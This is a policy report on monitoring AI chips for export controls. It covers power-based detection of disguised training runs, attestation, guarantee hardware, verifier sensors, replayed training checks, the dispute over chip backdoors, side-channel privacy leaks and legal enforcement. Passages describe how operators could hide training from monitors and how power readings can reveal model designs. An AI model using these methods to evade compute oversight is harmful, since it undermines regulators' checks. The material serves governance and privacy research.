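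The test caught 44 percent of training runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day when they used the disguise that hid 73 percent of five-minute recordings. Longer monitoring would have caught few of the rest, because each kept the same basic pace and background all day and so stayed hard to detect. The researchers also warn that false alarms could be more correlated at a real site than in their simulation, for example if the same background work continued for weeks.

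### From the laboratory to a working data center

The experiments on real hardware used at most eight chips at a time, while leading developers use many thousands. The only study of a whole facility is a simulation. Rahman and Tajdari cite research on Microsoft's cloud that found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference. This suggests the signal exists in commercial data centers, but not that an inspector could find it if an operator wanted to hide it.

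Large training runs may be easier to detect than laboratory runs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread across several chips, even with disguises it had not been trained on, partly because the chips had to exchange data. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm of training changed the chip's power draw by only about 0.4 percent, because the chip had no others to wait for.

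False alarms will probably be the harder problem. A commercial data center may run hundreds of programs that no researcher thought to include in a dataset. Rahman and Tajdari list inference for many simultaneous users, data processing and predictive analytics among the gaps in their own dataset. The most useful next experiment would be to record a working data center for several weeks and compare the alarms with what its customers were doing. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips with an external meter, which would at least replace the simulated training.

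### What the label "training" leaves out

A regulator could not tell from even a perfect classifier whose model a chip was training or what the model was for. Rahman and Tajdari designed theirs to work without access to the model or its data, which is better for privacy but means it could give the same answer for a Japanese weather firm and a Chinese AI developer.

The label also covers very different amounts of computing. Rahman and Tajdari's training runs include a small image classifier as well as language models with 70 billion parameters. A regulator trying to find a run above a legal threshold would have to know how many chips worked on the same model and for how long. An alarm doesn't prove that a new model exists, because Kimpson's monitor also flagged a run that discarded every parameter update.

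Reinforcement learning is hard to classify because it mixes training with inference. A model generates many answers and then learns from their scores, so one job can include long periods of inference between updates. Rahman and Tajdari do not list reinforcement learning among their kinds of training, which is an important omission because developers now use it widely to improve models' reasoning and coding.

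The experiments on detecting training all treat inference as permitted work. Under BIS's November 2026 rule, however, a data center that rents enough computing power to a Chinese company generally needs a licence even if the company only runs a finished model, so correctly classifying the work as inference would not excuse the lack of a licence.

The label also would not show whether the rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems applies, because companies both train and run such systems. None of these studies reports testing whether a classifier can distinguish a recommender from a language model.

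## Making measurements trustworthy when the operator is not

The classifiers described above work only if their readings are accurate, but a data center's owner controls the machines that collect them. Nvidia described the tool that became Fleet Intelligence as a "customer-installed software agent", according to Heise's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*. If a company could change the numbers such an agent reports, it could hide a training run without disguising the training itself.

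To rely on telemetry from an owner it doesn't trust, a regulator needs three protections:

- readings that the owner cannot alter;
- a signed channel to the verifier (the regulator, or whoever checks on its behalf), so that nobody can change a message on the way or send one in another chip's name;
- proof that the monitoring software is the genuine version.

A signature protects a reading only after the chip signs it, and a chip with altered software will sign false readings. Even unaltered software will report a wrong number if somebody has tampered with the sensor. The owner can also stop sending messages, so the verifier has to treat missing messages as a failed check.

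### Secure boot and attestation

Signed channels and proof of genuine software both rely on digital signatures, as do the signed replies in location checks. A device signs a message with its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of the message has changed.

Secure boot uses signatures to restrict which firmware a chip will run:

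1. The manufacturer fuses keys into the chip and signs each approved version of the firmware.
2. When the chip starts, a small built-in program checks the signature on the firmware.
3. If the signature is wrong, the chip does not run the firmware. Some chips also reject versions older than a stored version number, so an owner cannot go back to one with a known flaw.

Attestation lets a verifier elsewhere find out what the chip has loaded:

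1. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip calculates a hash of its firmware, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the firmware does.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with its private key.
4. The verifier checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the hash matches an approved version.

The H100 has both features. Nvidia's location software also uses the security functions in its chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. These functions are part of confidential computing, which keeps code and data in a protected area that other users of the machine, and even its owner, should not be able to read.

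Nvidia built confidential computing mainly to protect cloud customers, not to protect a regulator from a chip's owner, who can take it apart. Ansari quotes a report from RAND, a US research organisation, which found that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

Attestation also covers only the software that the owner chooses to attest. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that attestation makes records harder to falsify but does not stop a developer from running other software without monitoring. A regulator would therefore need valid reports from every chip, covering all the time the chip could have been running.

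### Mechanisms inside the chip

One way to get such reports is to build the monitoring into the chip. Drawing on an August 2024 workshop of hardware, machine learning and policy researchers, O'Gara and colleagues describe mechanisms that include signed reports of how much computing a chip has done and which data it used. Encrypted links between chips could show which ones worked together on a training run. With offline licensing, a chip would need a valid digital licence to keep working.

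Some of the parts needed for trustworthy measurement already exist, since the H100 counts its floating-point operations and the traffic on its links. But according to Ansari, Nvidia designed these counters for finding faults, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering an adversary, though good enough for domestic rules where the provider cooperates.

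Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a more ambitious design. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor the data and instructions going in and out. If a developer promised to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP, the guarantee processors could count the operations across all the chips in the run and sign a statement that the total was within the limit. The verifier would receive the statement but not the model or the data.

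Encrypting the traffic has a cost. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. For the H100's fast links to neighbouring chips, which carry up to 900 billion bytes a second, that comes to

900 billion × 75 ÷ 1,980 trillion ≈ 3 percent

of the chip's peak 8-bit speed. Encrypting all traffic to its memory would take about 11 percent. Dedicated circuits could do the work instead, but they would need space and power. The enclosure must also let out the heat of a chip that can draw 1,200 watts without leaving an opening for tools.

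Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add such functions:

| Place of the change | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside new chips | Hardest to remove, with the best view of the data | Takes years and does nothing for installed chips |
| Hardware added to existing machines | Works with installed chips | Easier to separate from the chip |
| Firmware update | Quick, and runs on the chip itself | Depends on the chip's existing security and usually needs the manufacturer's signature |
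| Software on the host computer | Quickest, and outsiders can write it | The owner can run something else |

Chip security has a poor record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the protections of leading companies. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in confidential computing and related security technologies made by Intel and AMD. These discoveries are partly a good sign, because they show that people are looking for flaws, but a flaw in the hardware itself usually remains until the owner replaces the chip.

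### How long new chips would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Developers of the most advanced models would then need 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop using the older generation. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if Nvidia began work in January 2027, the change would be complete between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

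Ansari cites a slightly longer estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread. The two estimates share an author, Onni Aarne, so their similarity is not strong confirmation.

Even these dates may be too early for export controls, because older chips will matter for inference long after the most advanced developers have replaced them. An H100 that is too slow to train a leading model in 2031 can still run a useful one, and 759 of them would exceed BIS's threshold for remote access.

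Replacing every insecure chip early would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the 20.2 million advanced chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite would cost about $600 billion, though many of those chips are other models with different prices.

Adding hardware to installed machines would be faster. A guarantee processor could go into a spare slot in the server or replace the network card, which handles traffic between servers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (November 2024) estimated that one version could probably be designed and tested in under two years if someone made a serious effort to develop it. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements, but this is only one part of the system. In April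 2026, Ansari still rated FlexHEGs as needing research and development.

Chip companies have little commercial reason to add security features quickly. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, suggested giving them one by allowing larger exports of chips with certified security features. Under the licence exception then in force, a company in a partly restricted country could receive up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga would have lowered that limit to 200 in places at risk of diversion, unless the chips had the certified features. After ten months, the draft would have accepted applications for chips that limit their own misuse, but Petrie and Aarne expect new hardware to take far longer. Burga would not have relied on the features in China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat them.

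The Chip Security Act might not provide that push either. The committee's version, quoted by Rehman, requires techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. A company could therefore comply using existing methods, without developing a guarantee processor.

### Sensors that the verifier owns

A verifier can avoid trusting the AI chip by attaching its own instruments. Baker and colleagues consider sensors for physical quantities such as power, and network taps, which record samples of the data that chips exchange. The instruments still need sealed casings, signing keys and genuine software, but a current sensor is far simpler to examine than an H100, which has 80 billion transistors. The sensor's designer can also put security ahead of speed.

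The owner also needs to be able to trust the measuring devices. A foreign government's device on a company's power cables might contain a hidden microphone or transmitter, and a network tap could copy valuable data. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, public design and take apart a random sample of the devices. The owner would limit how much data a device could send out, and the verifier would check the seals for signs of tampering.

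Fitting a power sensor to each of the 125 servers in Malaysia would be a small job, but fitting one to every AI chip in the world would mean making and installing millions. A sensor on each rack would be cheaper, but the verifier would be less certain about what individual chips were doing.

Network taps could provide more detail than power readings, since they record the data that machines exchange. But the fastest links are built into the hardware around the chips, and tapping all of them would require manufacturers to redesign that hardware. Taps farther away miss much of the traffic. If the data is encrypted, the verifier also needs the key, which the owner may reasonably refuse to give.

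Sensors are the most practical option for machines already in use, because putting a meter on a chip's power supply doesn't require replacing the chip. But the readings still have to be interpreted, and even accurate readings can leave room for the large amounts of hidden computing that Kimpson and colleagues calculated. Baker and colleagues conclude that sensors suit rules under which a small undeclared share of computing would not matter much.

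### Repeating samples of the declared work

A verifier could also ask what the chips were doing and repeat part of it. Researchers had already shown how a developer might keep a record to prove that it had trained a model. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to regulation, in a proposal that Ansari describes. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. During training, the chip's firmware regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and records a hash of it.
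2. The verifier receives the hash, while the weights stay with the developer.
3. Later, the developer declares the run and hands over the code, data and saved copies for checking.
4. The verifier picks parts of the run at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next and compares the results. Small numerical differences are normal.

The hashes fix the record in advance, so a developer can't wait to see which part the verifier picks and then invent a suitable copy.

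The customer in the earlier example rented 4,000 H100s for 60 days. If the chips saved a copy every hour, the run would have 1,440 parts. If 72 of those parts, or 5 percent, are false because the customer was using the chips for something else, a verifier that repeats 60 parts has about a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one of them. The repeats take 240,000 chip-hours, about 4 percent of the original run. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $480,000, and a separate cluster of 400 H100s could finish in 25 days.

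The calculation assumes that every false part fails the test. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake a record that passes, and that a verifier would need further tests of the code and data to prevent this. Shavit likewise left a provably secure and efficient version to future work.

Repeating declared work also cannot reveal work that nobody declared. Baker and colleagues would combine it with compute accounting, which resembles a provisioning audit but compares the available chip-hours with the declared work instead of the provider's bills. If the repeats show that the declared training needed only 5 million of the customer's 5.76 million chip-hours, the remaining 760,000 could have kept about 528 chips busy with undeclared work for the whole period. But the customer may have run its program inefficiently, so the verifier also needs a good estimate of how fast the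 program should run. Power sensors could help show whether the chips were idle.

The verifier must do all this somewhere the developer will accept. Shavit suggested a neutral cluster that both sides trust. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and operates the machines, while the developer guards the outside of the room and limits what leaves it. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". It would be easier to arrange between a regulator and a company in the same country than between the United States and China.

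Current chips can save copies of a model, and large developers already do this in case a machine fails. Such a scheme could therefore cover installed chips from the day it started. Their earlier work would be much harder to check, because a verifier cannot obtain hashes that nobody recorded.

Recording hashes in the chip also requires firmware that the owner cannot change. Petrie and Aarne mention that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing signed training records using the security functions in existing processors. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's early-access version of confidential computing supported only a single server. Ansari gives a tighter limit of one AI chip but relies on a 2024 source, so that part of the rating may be out of date for newer chips.

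### Why the feasibility ratings differ

Ansari rates mechanisms as deployable now, possible in the near term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The table combines these ratings with the evidence on timing.

| Design | Ansari's rating | Time needed | Installed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic attestation with existing features | Near-term | Mostly engineering on present chips | Only those with the right security features |
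| Metering and FlexHEGs | Needs research and development | 3.7–7.9 years for new chips to displace old ones | Possible with added hardware |
| Power sensors | Deployable for rough monitoring, near-term for identifying AI | Depends on making and fitting the sensors | Yes |
| Repeating declared work | Needs research and development | Depends on better tests and a trusted cluster | Yes, for future work |

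Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic. They treat inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, chip mechanisms and repeated work as technically sufficient, in combination, to prevent violations at a known site. Ansari examines many of the same mechanisms and concludes that those an international treaty would need most are the least mature.

Part of the disagreement comes from judging a whole system instead of its parts. Inspectors can make up for a weak sensor, and Scher and Thiergart also argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. But Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence depends above all on the authorities turning the chips off as a last resort if monitoring leaves too much doubt. Verifying that a chip is off is much easier than verifying what it is computing.

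That may be acceptable under a treaty to prevent a catastrophe, but it would be a poor way to supervise the Malaysian company, which would lose its business whenever a reading was unclear. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis, so their rating does not show that such a system would work for ordinary exports, for which Ansari's lower ratings are the better guide.

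Ansari does not require perfect security. Even a government with an advanced laboratory would find it uneconomic to alter thousands of chips one by one, and inspectors could look for traces of tampering. A flaw inserted at the factory is more worrying because it could affect every chip in a production run.

### The dispute over hidden access and remote disabling

A function that lets a regulator check a chip might also let someone spy on the chip's owner or disable the chip. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking and unnamed American experts who believed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips. Nvidia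 denied that its chips had backdoors.

Tang's account mentions no technical test that found one. The US government had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier, and China may have had commercial or diplomatic reasons to pressure Nvidia. Still, a Chinese buyer could reasonably worry about a proposal in Congress to track chips, even if the H20 itself was clean.

Within a week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a reply, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argues that a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because one weakness could endanger every system that used the chip. Nvidia's chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, where an unexpected shutdown could be dangerous.

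Reber's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but included a backdoor for the government, and researchers soon found serious flaws. Reber contrasts such hardware with optional software that a customer installs knowingly and can control.

The argument is strong against secret access and against a switch that lets one party disable chips worldwide, but much weaker against a meter that can only send a signed reading. Customer control is also a problem for a regulator, because a dishonest customer can turn the software off. Nvidia has moved some way from purely optional monitoring by requiring neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, though as a condition of doing business rather than through a permanent circuit in the chip. The Decoder reports that experts told Reuters location checks need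 not weaken a chip's security.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (FlexHEG, 2025) separates reporting from disabling and makes the enforcement of rules optional. For checking past use, Petrie and Aarne consider it enough for the enclosure to show signs of tampering. Only a guarantee about future use would require the enclosure to disable the chip when someone broke in. If a million enclosures did this with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand a year, they would destroy 1,000 working chips annually, worth $30 million at $30,000 each.

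To guard against hidden functions, Petrie and Aarne would publish the design of the guarantee processor and let outsiders compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Three processors from different manufacturers could also check one another's results. Several parties named in advance would have to approve any change to the rules. Baker and colleagues suggest a further option in which the verifier can see when a chip receives a licence but cannot refuse it.

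These measures address the fear of a secret backdoor well, provided that outsiders can inspect the hardware. They help less with a power that everyone knows about. A Malaysian company could read every line of the public code and still worry that the US government would withhold its licences during a trade dispute. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce that risk, but according to Ansari, nobody has yet worked out a detailed design for this.

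## What monitoring reveals about lawful users

A regulator that monitors chips will collect most of its data from companies that follow the rules. Their objections, usually grouped together as privacy concerns, involve three different kinds of information. Personal data is information about identifiable people, such as a patient's diagnosis or an employee's log-in times. Trade secrets are facts that a company profits from keeping secret, such as the design of its model. State secrets include what a ministry or an army is computing, and sometimes how much it can compute.

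Monitoring can expose secrets even when it collects no personal data. The number of chips at an address, for example, may be classified if the address belongs to a defence ministry. O'Gara and colleagues also worry that developers who fear leaks to their rivals may work faster and take less care over safety.

### Five levels of observation

| Level | What an observer learns | Who usually has the information | Question it can answer |
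|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip registry | Serial numbers, owner, declared location | Whoever runs the registry | Who should have this chip, and where? |
| 2. Customer identity | Names, owners, payment details, log-in times | Cloud provider | Is the customer a restricted party? |
| 3. Total usage | Number of chips and hours | Cloud provider | Could the customer have passed a computing threshold? |
| 4. Telemetry | Power, temperature, memory use | Operator, or a verifier with its own sensor | Is this training or inference? |
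| 5. Content | Code, data, model weights, outputs | Normally only the customer | What is the model for? |

Suppose a German hospital group rents 256 H100s for 30 days in an American cloud company's data center in Ireland. It trains a model on its patients' scans and notes.

The registry lists 256 chips in Ireland that belong to the cloud company. The hospital group does not appear in it at all.

At the second level, the provider knows the group's name, directors and payment method. It also has the IP addresses and log-in times of the staff who use the cluster, which are personal data. It has no information about patients, but it can already tell that the customer has no parent company in China.

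The bill, at the third level, is for 184,320 chip-hours, or about $370,000 at $2 an hour. The most computing that the chips could have done with 16-bit numbers is

256 × 989 trillion × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Even with 8-bit numbers, the maximum computation is less than a seventh of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so a regulator concerned only with that threshold has no need to investigate further. A rival hospital that saw the bill would learn the project's rough budget, but little else.

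Telemetry would add nine readings per chip every second, or about six billion over the month. These would probably confirm that the group is training a model, which it isn't hiding. They might also show when its runs crashed and how well its engineers use the chips.

Only the content would show that the model analyzes medical scans rather than, say, drone footage. An inspector with full access could also read the diagnoses and copy the finished model.

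### Is telemetry "content-agnostic"?

Rahman and Tajdari call telemetry "content-agnostic" because a monitor can collect it without access to the model, its settings or its data. The term fairly describes how the readings are collected, but someone may still be able to infer part of the content from them.

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) held a $3 magnetic sensor against a graphics chip's power cable and recorded about 47,000 readings a second. Each kind of operation in a neural network produced a recognisable signal. They used these signals to recover the exact sequence of operations in 40 of 64 test networks. They also reconstructed seven well-known image-recognition networks, and the copies performed almost as well as the originals when trained on the same data.

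The method recovered the networks' structure but not their trained weights. The signal varied with the size of the input but not with the values in it. A similar sensor might therefore expose the design of the hospital group's model, which is a trade secret, without exposing any patient's scan. The tests used consumer and workstation chips, and mostly image networks, so they don't show how well the method would work on a large language model in a data center.

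Xiao, Feng and colleagues have since recovered network designs from radio emissions up to six metres away, using five consumer chips. They estimated the layers' settings with 94 percent accuracy.

Slower readings can also reveal what kind of model a user is running. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) identified a language model's family with 95 percent accuracy, using only the power and temperature that Nvidia's standard software reports, at seven readings a second. They were choosing among eight public models, which is much easier than working out an unfamiliar design. But many companies start from a public model, and a hospital might not want its competitors to know which one.

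The evidence on personal data is newer and weaker. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, studied models that keep a compressed memory of a conversation. They gave such a model text by synthetic authors, then sent it fixed public requests while recording the chip's power draw every 20 milliseconds. Their estimates of the authors' ages from these readings were off by 7.8 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age.

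The test had only 60 authors and required 320 seconds of repeated requests for each, as well as calibration on other people's text. Fu and colleagues did better with a probe on a small programmable chip, recovering a private fact with four possible values for 51 of 64 people, when guessing would have been right for about 16. Both experiments show that power readings can contain information about the people whose data a chip is processing, though neither shows that a regulator could read medical records from a power meter.

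Other measurements reveal far more. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many smaller networks. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, reconstructed 91.2 percent of the tokens in short passages using only a record of which networks the model chose. Adding noise made this harder but not impossible. An ordinary power meter does not record these choices, but someone might be able to infer them from a network tap between machines.

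These results create a problem for sensors meant to catch disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp still classified workloads well at just over 39,000 samples a second, close to the rate at which Maia and colleagues recovered network designs. A sensor fast enough to classify workloads may therefore collect much of the data someone needs to recover a network's design. A whole-building meter that takes two readings a second should reveal much less about any one customer, because it combines the power use of many chips.

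For the hospital group, the main risk during training is that monitoring exposes the design of its model. None of these experiments recovered training records from power measurements. The risk to patients could grow later if the group runs an assistant that keeps a patient's history in memory while it answers questions.

### Ways to disclose less

The simplest protection is to monitor fewer chips. O'Gara and colleagues would cover only high-performance AI chips in large systems, and they cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023. Almost no one's own devices would be monitored. But one monitored cluster can process data about millions of people, so the share of chips understates the share of the public affected.

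A regulator could also receive only a yes or no answer. The guarantee processors described earlier could confirm that the hospital group's total was below 10²⁵ FLOP without reporting the total. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* extends this idea to claims that something did not happen. A company that runs simulations could combine the records of all its jobs into one statement that its chips did no AI work in a particular month.

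Even yes-or-no answers can disclose a lot if the regulator keeps asking. Ten well-chosen questions can narrow a number to about a thousandth of its original range, so the rules should fix the questions in advance. False alarms can also be hard to correct. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer may not want to reveal its true workload to prove that it complied. A hospital may not be allowed to reveal its workload at all.

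Aggregation means reporting totals instead of individual readings. One daily total for the whole cluster would replace the six billion readings with 30 numbers. Those would be enough to check a computing threshold but useless for workload classification, which relies on changes from second to second. A total also conceals little when it covers only one customer. If the hospital group is the provider's only German client, the figure for Germany is the group's own usage.

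An independent auditor could examine the detailed records and give the government only its conclusion. The government would learn less, but another organisation would hold the sensitive data and could lose it. Audits also cost small customers proportionally more. A $50,000 audit would add about 14 percent to the hospital group's bill, compared with less than half a percent for the $11.5 million contract described earlier.

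Confidential computing could let an auditor test a model without being able to copy its weights, though the auditor and the developer would both have to trust the hardware. Confidential computing also conflicts directly with telemetry. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia, the company replied that customers should disable telemetry for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. The most private setting for the hospital group would therefore turn off the readings that a monitor needs. The provider could hide the readings from other customers and still send a signed copy to the verifier, but the group would then have to trust the verifier with them.

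Cryptographic proofs require less trust in the hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party shows that a statement about a calculation is true without revealing the data behind it. This takes extra computing, and for a neural network the amount can be enormous. If proving the hospital group's whole training run took 1,000 times as much computing as the run itself, it would cost about $370 million. Proving that 256 signed totals add up to less than a threshold would cost far less, but the proof would be only as reliable as the meters that produced the totals.

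Scher and Thiergart also use the term "zero-knowledge" for a design in which trusted hardware would compare a chip's memory with its declared workload and confirm that they match, without passing on sensitive details. This avoids most of the extra computing but brings back the need to trust the hardware.

### The Stored Communications Act and the proposed cloud rule

The US cloud rule proposed in January 2024 drew 522 comments, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The strongest legal objection concerned the Stored Communications Act of 1986. That law generally bars companies that offer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the US government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. It makes exceptions for customer consent and for emergencies that threaten life.

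Cloud providers seem to fit this description closely. Yet the proposed rule would have made them report a foreign customer's identity, payment details and training run within 15 days of learning about certain large AI projects. Salgado and Litt (2024) argued in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that a regulation cannot override a statute. The emergency-powers law behind the rule was also older and more general than the 1986 Act. Salgado had been a security director at Google, and Litt had been the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies.

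The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, made the same objection. CDT (2024) added that a subpoena would be enough to obtain much of the information, but that records of IP addresses might require a court order. The objection looks strong based on the text of the law, but no court decided the question because the government never put the rule into practice.

It applies mainly to automatic reporting. BIS can still use its subpoena power under export-control law to ask about a particular customer. The 1986 Act also lets providers share customer records, though not the content of communications, with people outside government. An independent auditor might therefore receive records that BIS could not collect routinely, unless a court decided that the auditor was acting for the government.

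This objection applies less to the November 2026 rule because it requires data center operators to examine their customers and apply for licences, rather than report each large training run to BIS. An operator can ask for a customer's consent before naming them in an application.

Some lawyers think the 1986 Act itself gives too little protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. McCutcheon's *Impractical and Unconstitutional* (2024) argues that the Act does not hold up after that ruling. *Carpenter* probably would not protect records of a company's chip-hours, since the case was about tracking a person's movements.

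### What cloud companies and rights groups wanted changed

Civil-liberties groups objected to the collection of data as well as its disclosure. CDT warned that providers would in effect have to ask users, including journalists and dissidents, for passports or similar documents to separate Americans from foreigners. It wanted providers to destroy these documents promptly after checking them. The rule would have made providers keep foreign customers' details for two years after an account closed. The Global Network Initiative warned in *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) that such stores of data would attract hackers and government orders.

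Industry groups were more concerned with cost and trust. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) argued that the AI reporting duty would "undermine trust in U.S. IaaS providers". USCBC, which represents American companies that do business with China, objected that providers would have to know whether a transaction could result in the training of a large model. This complaint was reasonable, because providers normally don't look at what their customers run.

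i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) proposed that providers rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. That would protect privacy well, but it would be no more reliable than an end-use statement at the sale. The software trade group BSA had a better idea, which was to require reports only when a foreign customer used a very large amount of computing, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. The hospital group could reach at most about a 150th of that at 16-bit speed, and a provider could establish this from the bill.

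### EU law and records held abroad

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, including the staff's names and log-in records, and gives patients' health data special protection. It would not protect the hospital group's chip-hours themselves. The GDPR also requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose. CDT considered the two-year retention period inconsistent with this principle.

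A US reporting duty would not by itself give the provider a legal basis to share personal data under the GDPR, because a legal obligation counts as a basis only if it comes from EU or member-state law. The provider would need another basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to the people concerned. Sending BIS only the customer's corporate name and total usage would avoid much of this difficulty.

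A demand for records stored in another country can subject a provider to two conflicting laws. A US appeals court ruled in 2016 that a warrant under the Stored Communications Act could not force Microsoft to hand over data on a server in Ireland, as LexBlog recounts. Congress reversed that result in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control wherever they store it.

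But under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, though the company may have other lawful grounds for the transfer. If a US authority demanded the hospital staff's log-in records, the American provider might have to disobey one government or ask a US court to limit the order, even if it kept the server in Ireland.

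China's Data Security Law is stricter and forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. This could matter for the January 2026 chip licences, because BIS's conditions in the Federal Register require applicants to list certain remote users. A Chinese data center might provide that list to get a licence but later refuse, or be unable, to give BIS its records for an investigation.

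### Could monitoring burden lawful users less than a ban?

A ban also burdens lawful users. O'Gara and colleagues argue that regulators would have less reason to keep chips out of whole countries if they could be confident about what the chips were doing. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024), Microsoft made a similar argument about cloud services. It asked BIS to restrict specific organisations instead of countries, and suggested customer checks in place of export controls.

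Less than three months later, Microsoft objected to the "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" in the proposed rule on customer checks (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). The two positions are consistent, since Microsoft wanted targeted checks. But they suggest that a company may welcome monitoring as an alternative to a ban and resist it once specific rules are proposed.

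Whether monitoring is the lighter burden depends on what the user would otherwise face. Since November 2026, a Malaysian cloud company has needed a licence to import even one server of H100s. If BIS refuses, a Malaysian hospital that hoped to rent the server may lose its project, even though nobody has looked at its data. The hospital would probably rather disclose its name and monthly usage. A hospital in Texas can already rent the same chips, so monitoring would only add a burden.

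The argument also assumes that governments would relax their bans in return. The January 2026 licences for China came close to such an exchange. But in November BIS gave data centers new duties to check their customers and added licence requirements for five countries at the same time. To prevent monitoring from expanding, O'Gara and colleagues want legal limits on who can see the data and a review at least once a year.

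Narrower rules can also require more intrusive evidence. The exemption for commercial recommender systems does, and so would an exemption for medical AI. To qualify for it, the hospital group would have to show an auditor information about its model, whereas a rule based on ownership and total usage would not require access to the model or the patient records.

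## Who can enforce, and against whom

The rules and measurements described so far matter only if a government can act on what they reveal, often against a company in another country. That requires five things:

1. The government has legal authority over the party.
2. The party has a duty that it can understand.
3. Somebody is reasonably likely to detect a breach.
4. The evidence meets the legal standard of proof.
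5. The penalty is large enough to matter to the party.

All five conditions have to hold. Suppose investigators detect half of all violations, prove half of those, and collect a penalty in 40 percent of the cases they prove. A violator then has a 10 percent chance of paying (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4), so only a penalty above $50 million would deter a company that expects to gain $5 million. Detecting every violation would lower that figure to $25 million. But if the government cannot collect from the company, better detection does not make the penalty a stronger deterrent.

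The table gives a rough assessment of four parties that might handle or use the same batch of chips.

| Condition | US exporter | US cloud company abroad | Malaysian data center | Chinese tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Strong | Strong | Exists through the chips, but needs local help | Weak inside China |
| Clear duty | Mostly | Uncertain near the 12 million TPP threshold | Uncertain near the threshold | Falls mainly on the provider |
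| Detection | Poor after a resale | Fairly good | Depends on visits and local records | Depends on the provider |
| Proof | Hard, because it turns on knowledge | Contracts and bills help | Records may be out of reach | Ownership may be hidden |
| Penalty | Fines, prison, loss of export rights | The same | Mainly loss of future chips | Mainly loss of access |

### American law and chips made in Taiwan

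BIS's authority over the Malaysian company comes from the chips. Nvidia's chips come out of a factory in Taiwan and may never enter the United States, so BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which can bring a foreign-made product under the EAR because of the technology behind it. For AI chips, the test has roughly three parts:

1. The chip is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product.
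2. Its performance puts it in a controlled category, such as 3A090.
3. It is going to a destination that the rule covers.

An H100 meets the first part because Nvidia designs it with American technology and the factory that makes it uses American chipmaking equipment. The third part no longer excludes any country. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope in November 2026. BIS had already widened its use of this approach in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

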